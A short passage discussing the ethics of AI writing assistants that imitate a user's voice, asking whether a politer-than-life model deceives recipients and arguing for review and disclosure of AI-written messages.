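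The user won't want a perfect copy either. She would probably like the assistant to leave out her typos and be more patient than she is. McIlroy-Young and colleagues ask whether it is deceptive to use a model secretly made more polite than its target, and whether that is any worse than following advice on how to sound polite. If she reads each draft before sending it, using the model seems little different from following advice. If the assistant replies by itself, people may credit her with patience she doesn't have, and she may be held to promises she never read. The assistant should therefore send only routine replies without asking her, and its messages should say that it wrote them. She should write her own thank-you notes, because people value them partly for the sender's effort.
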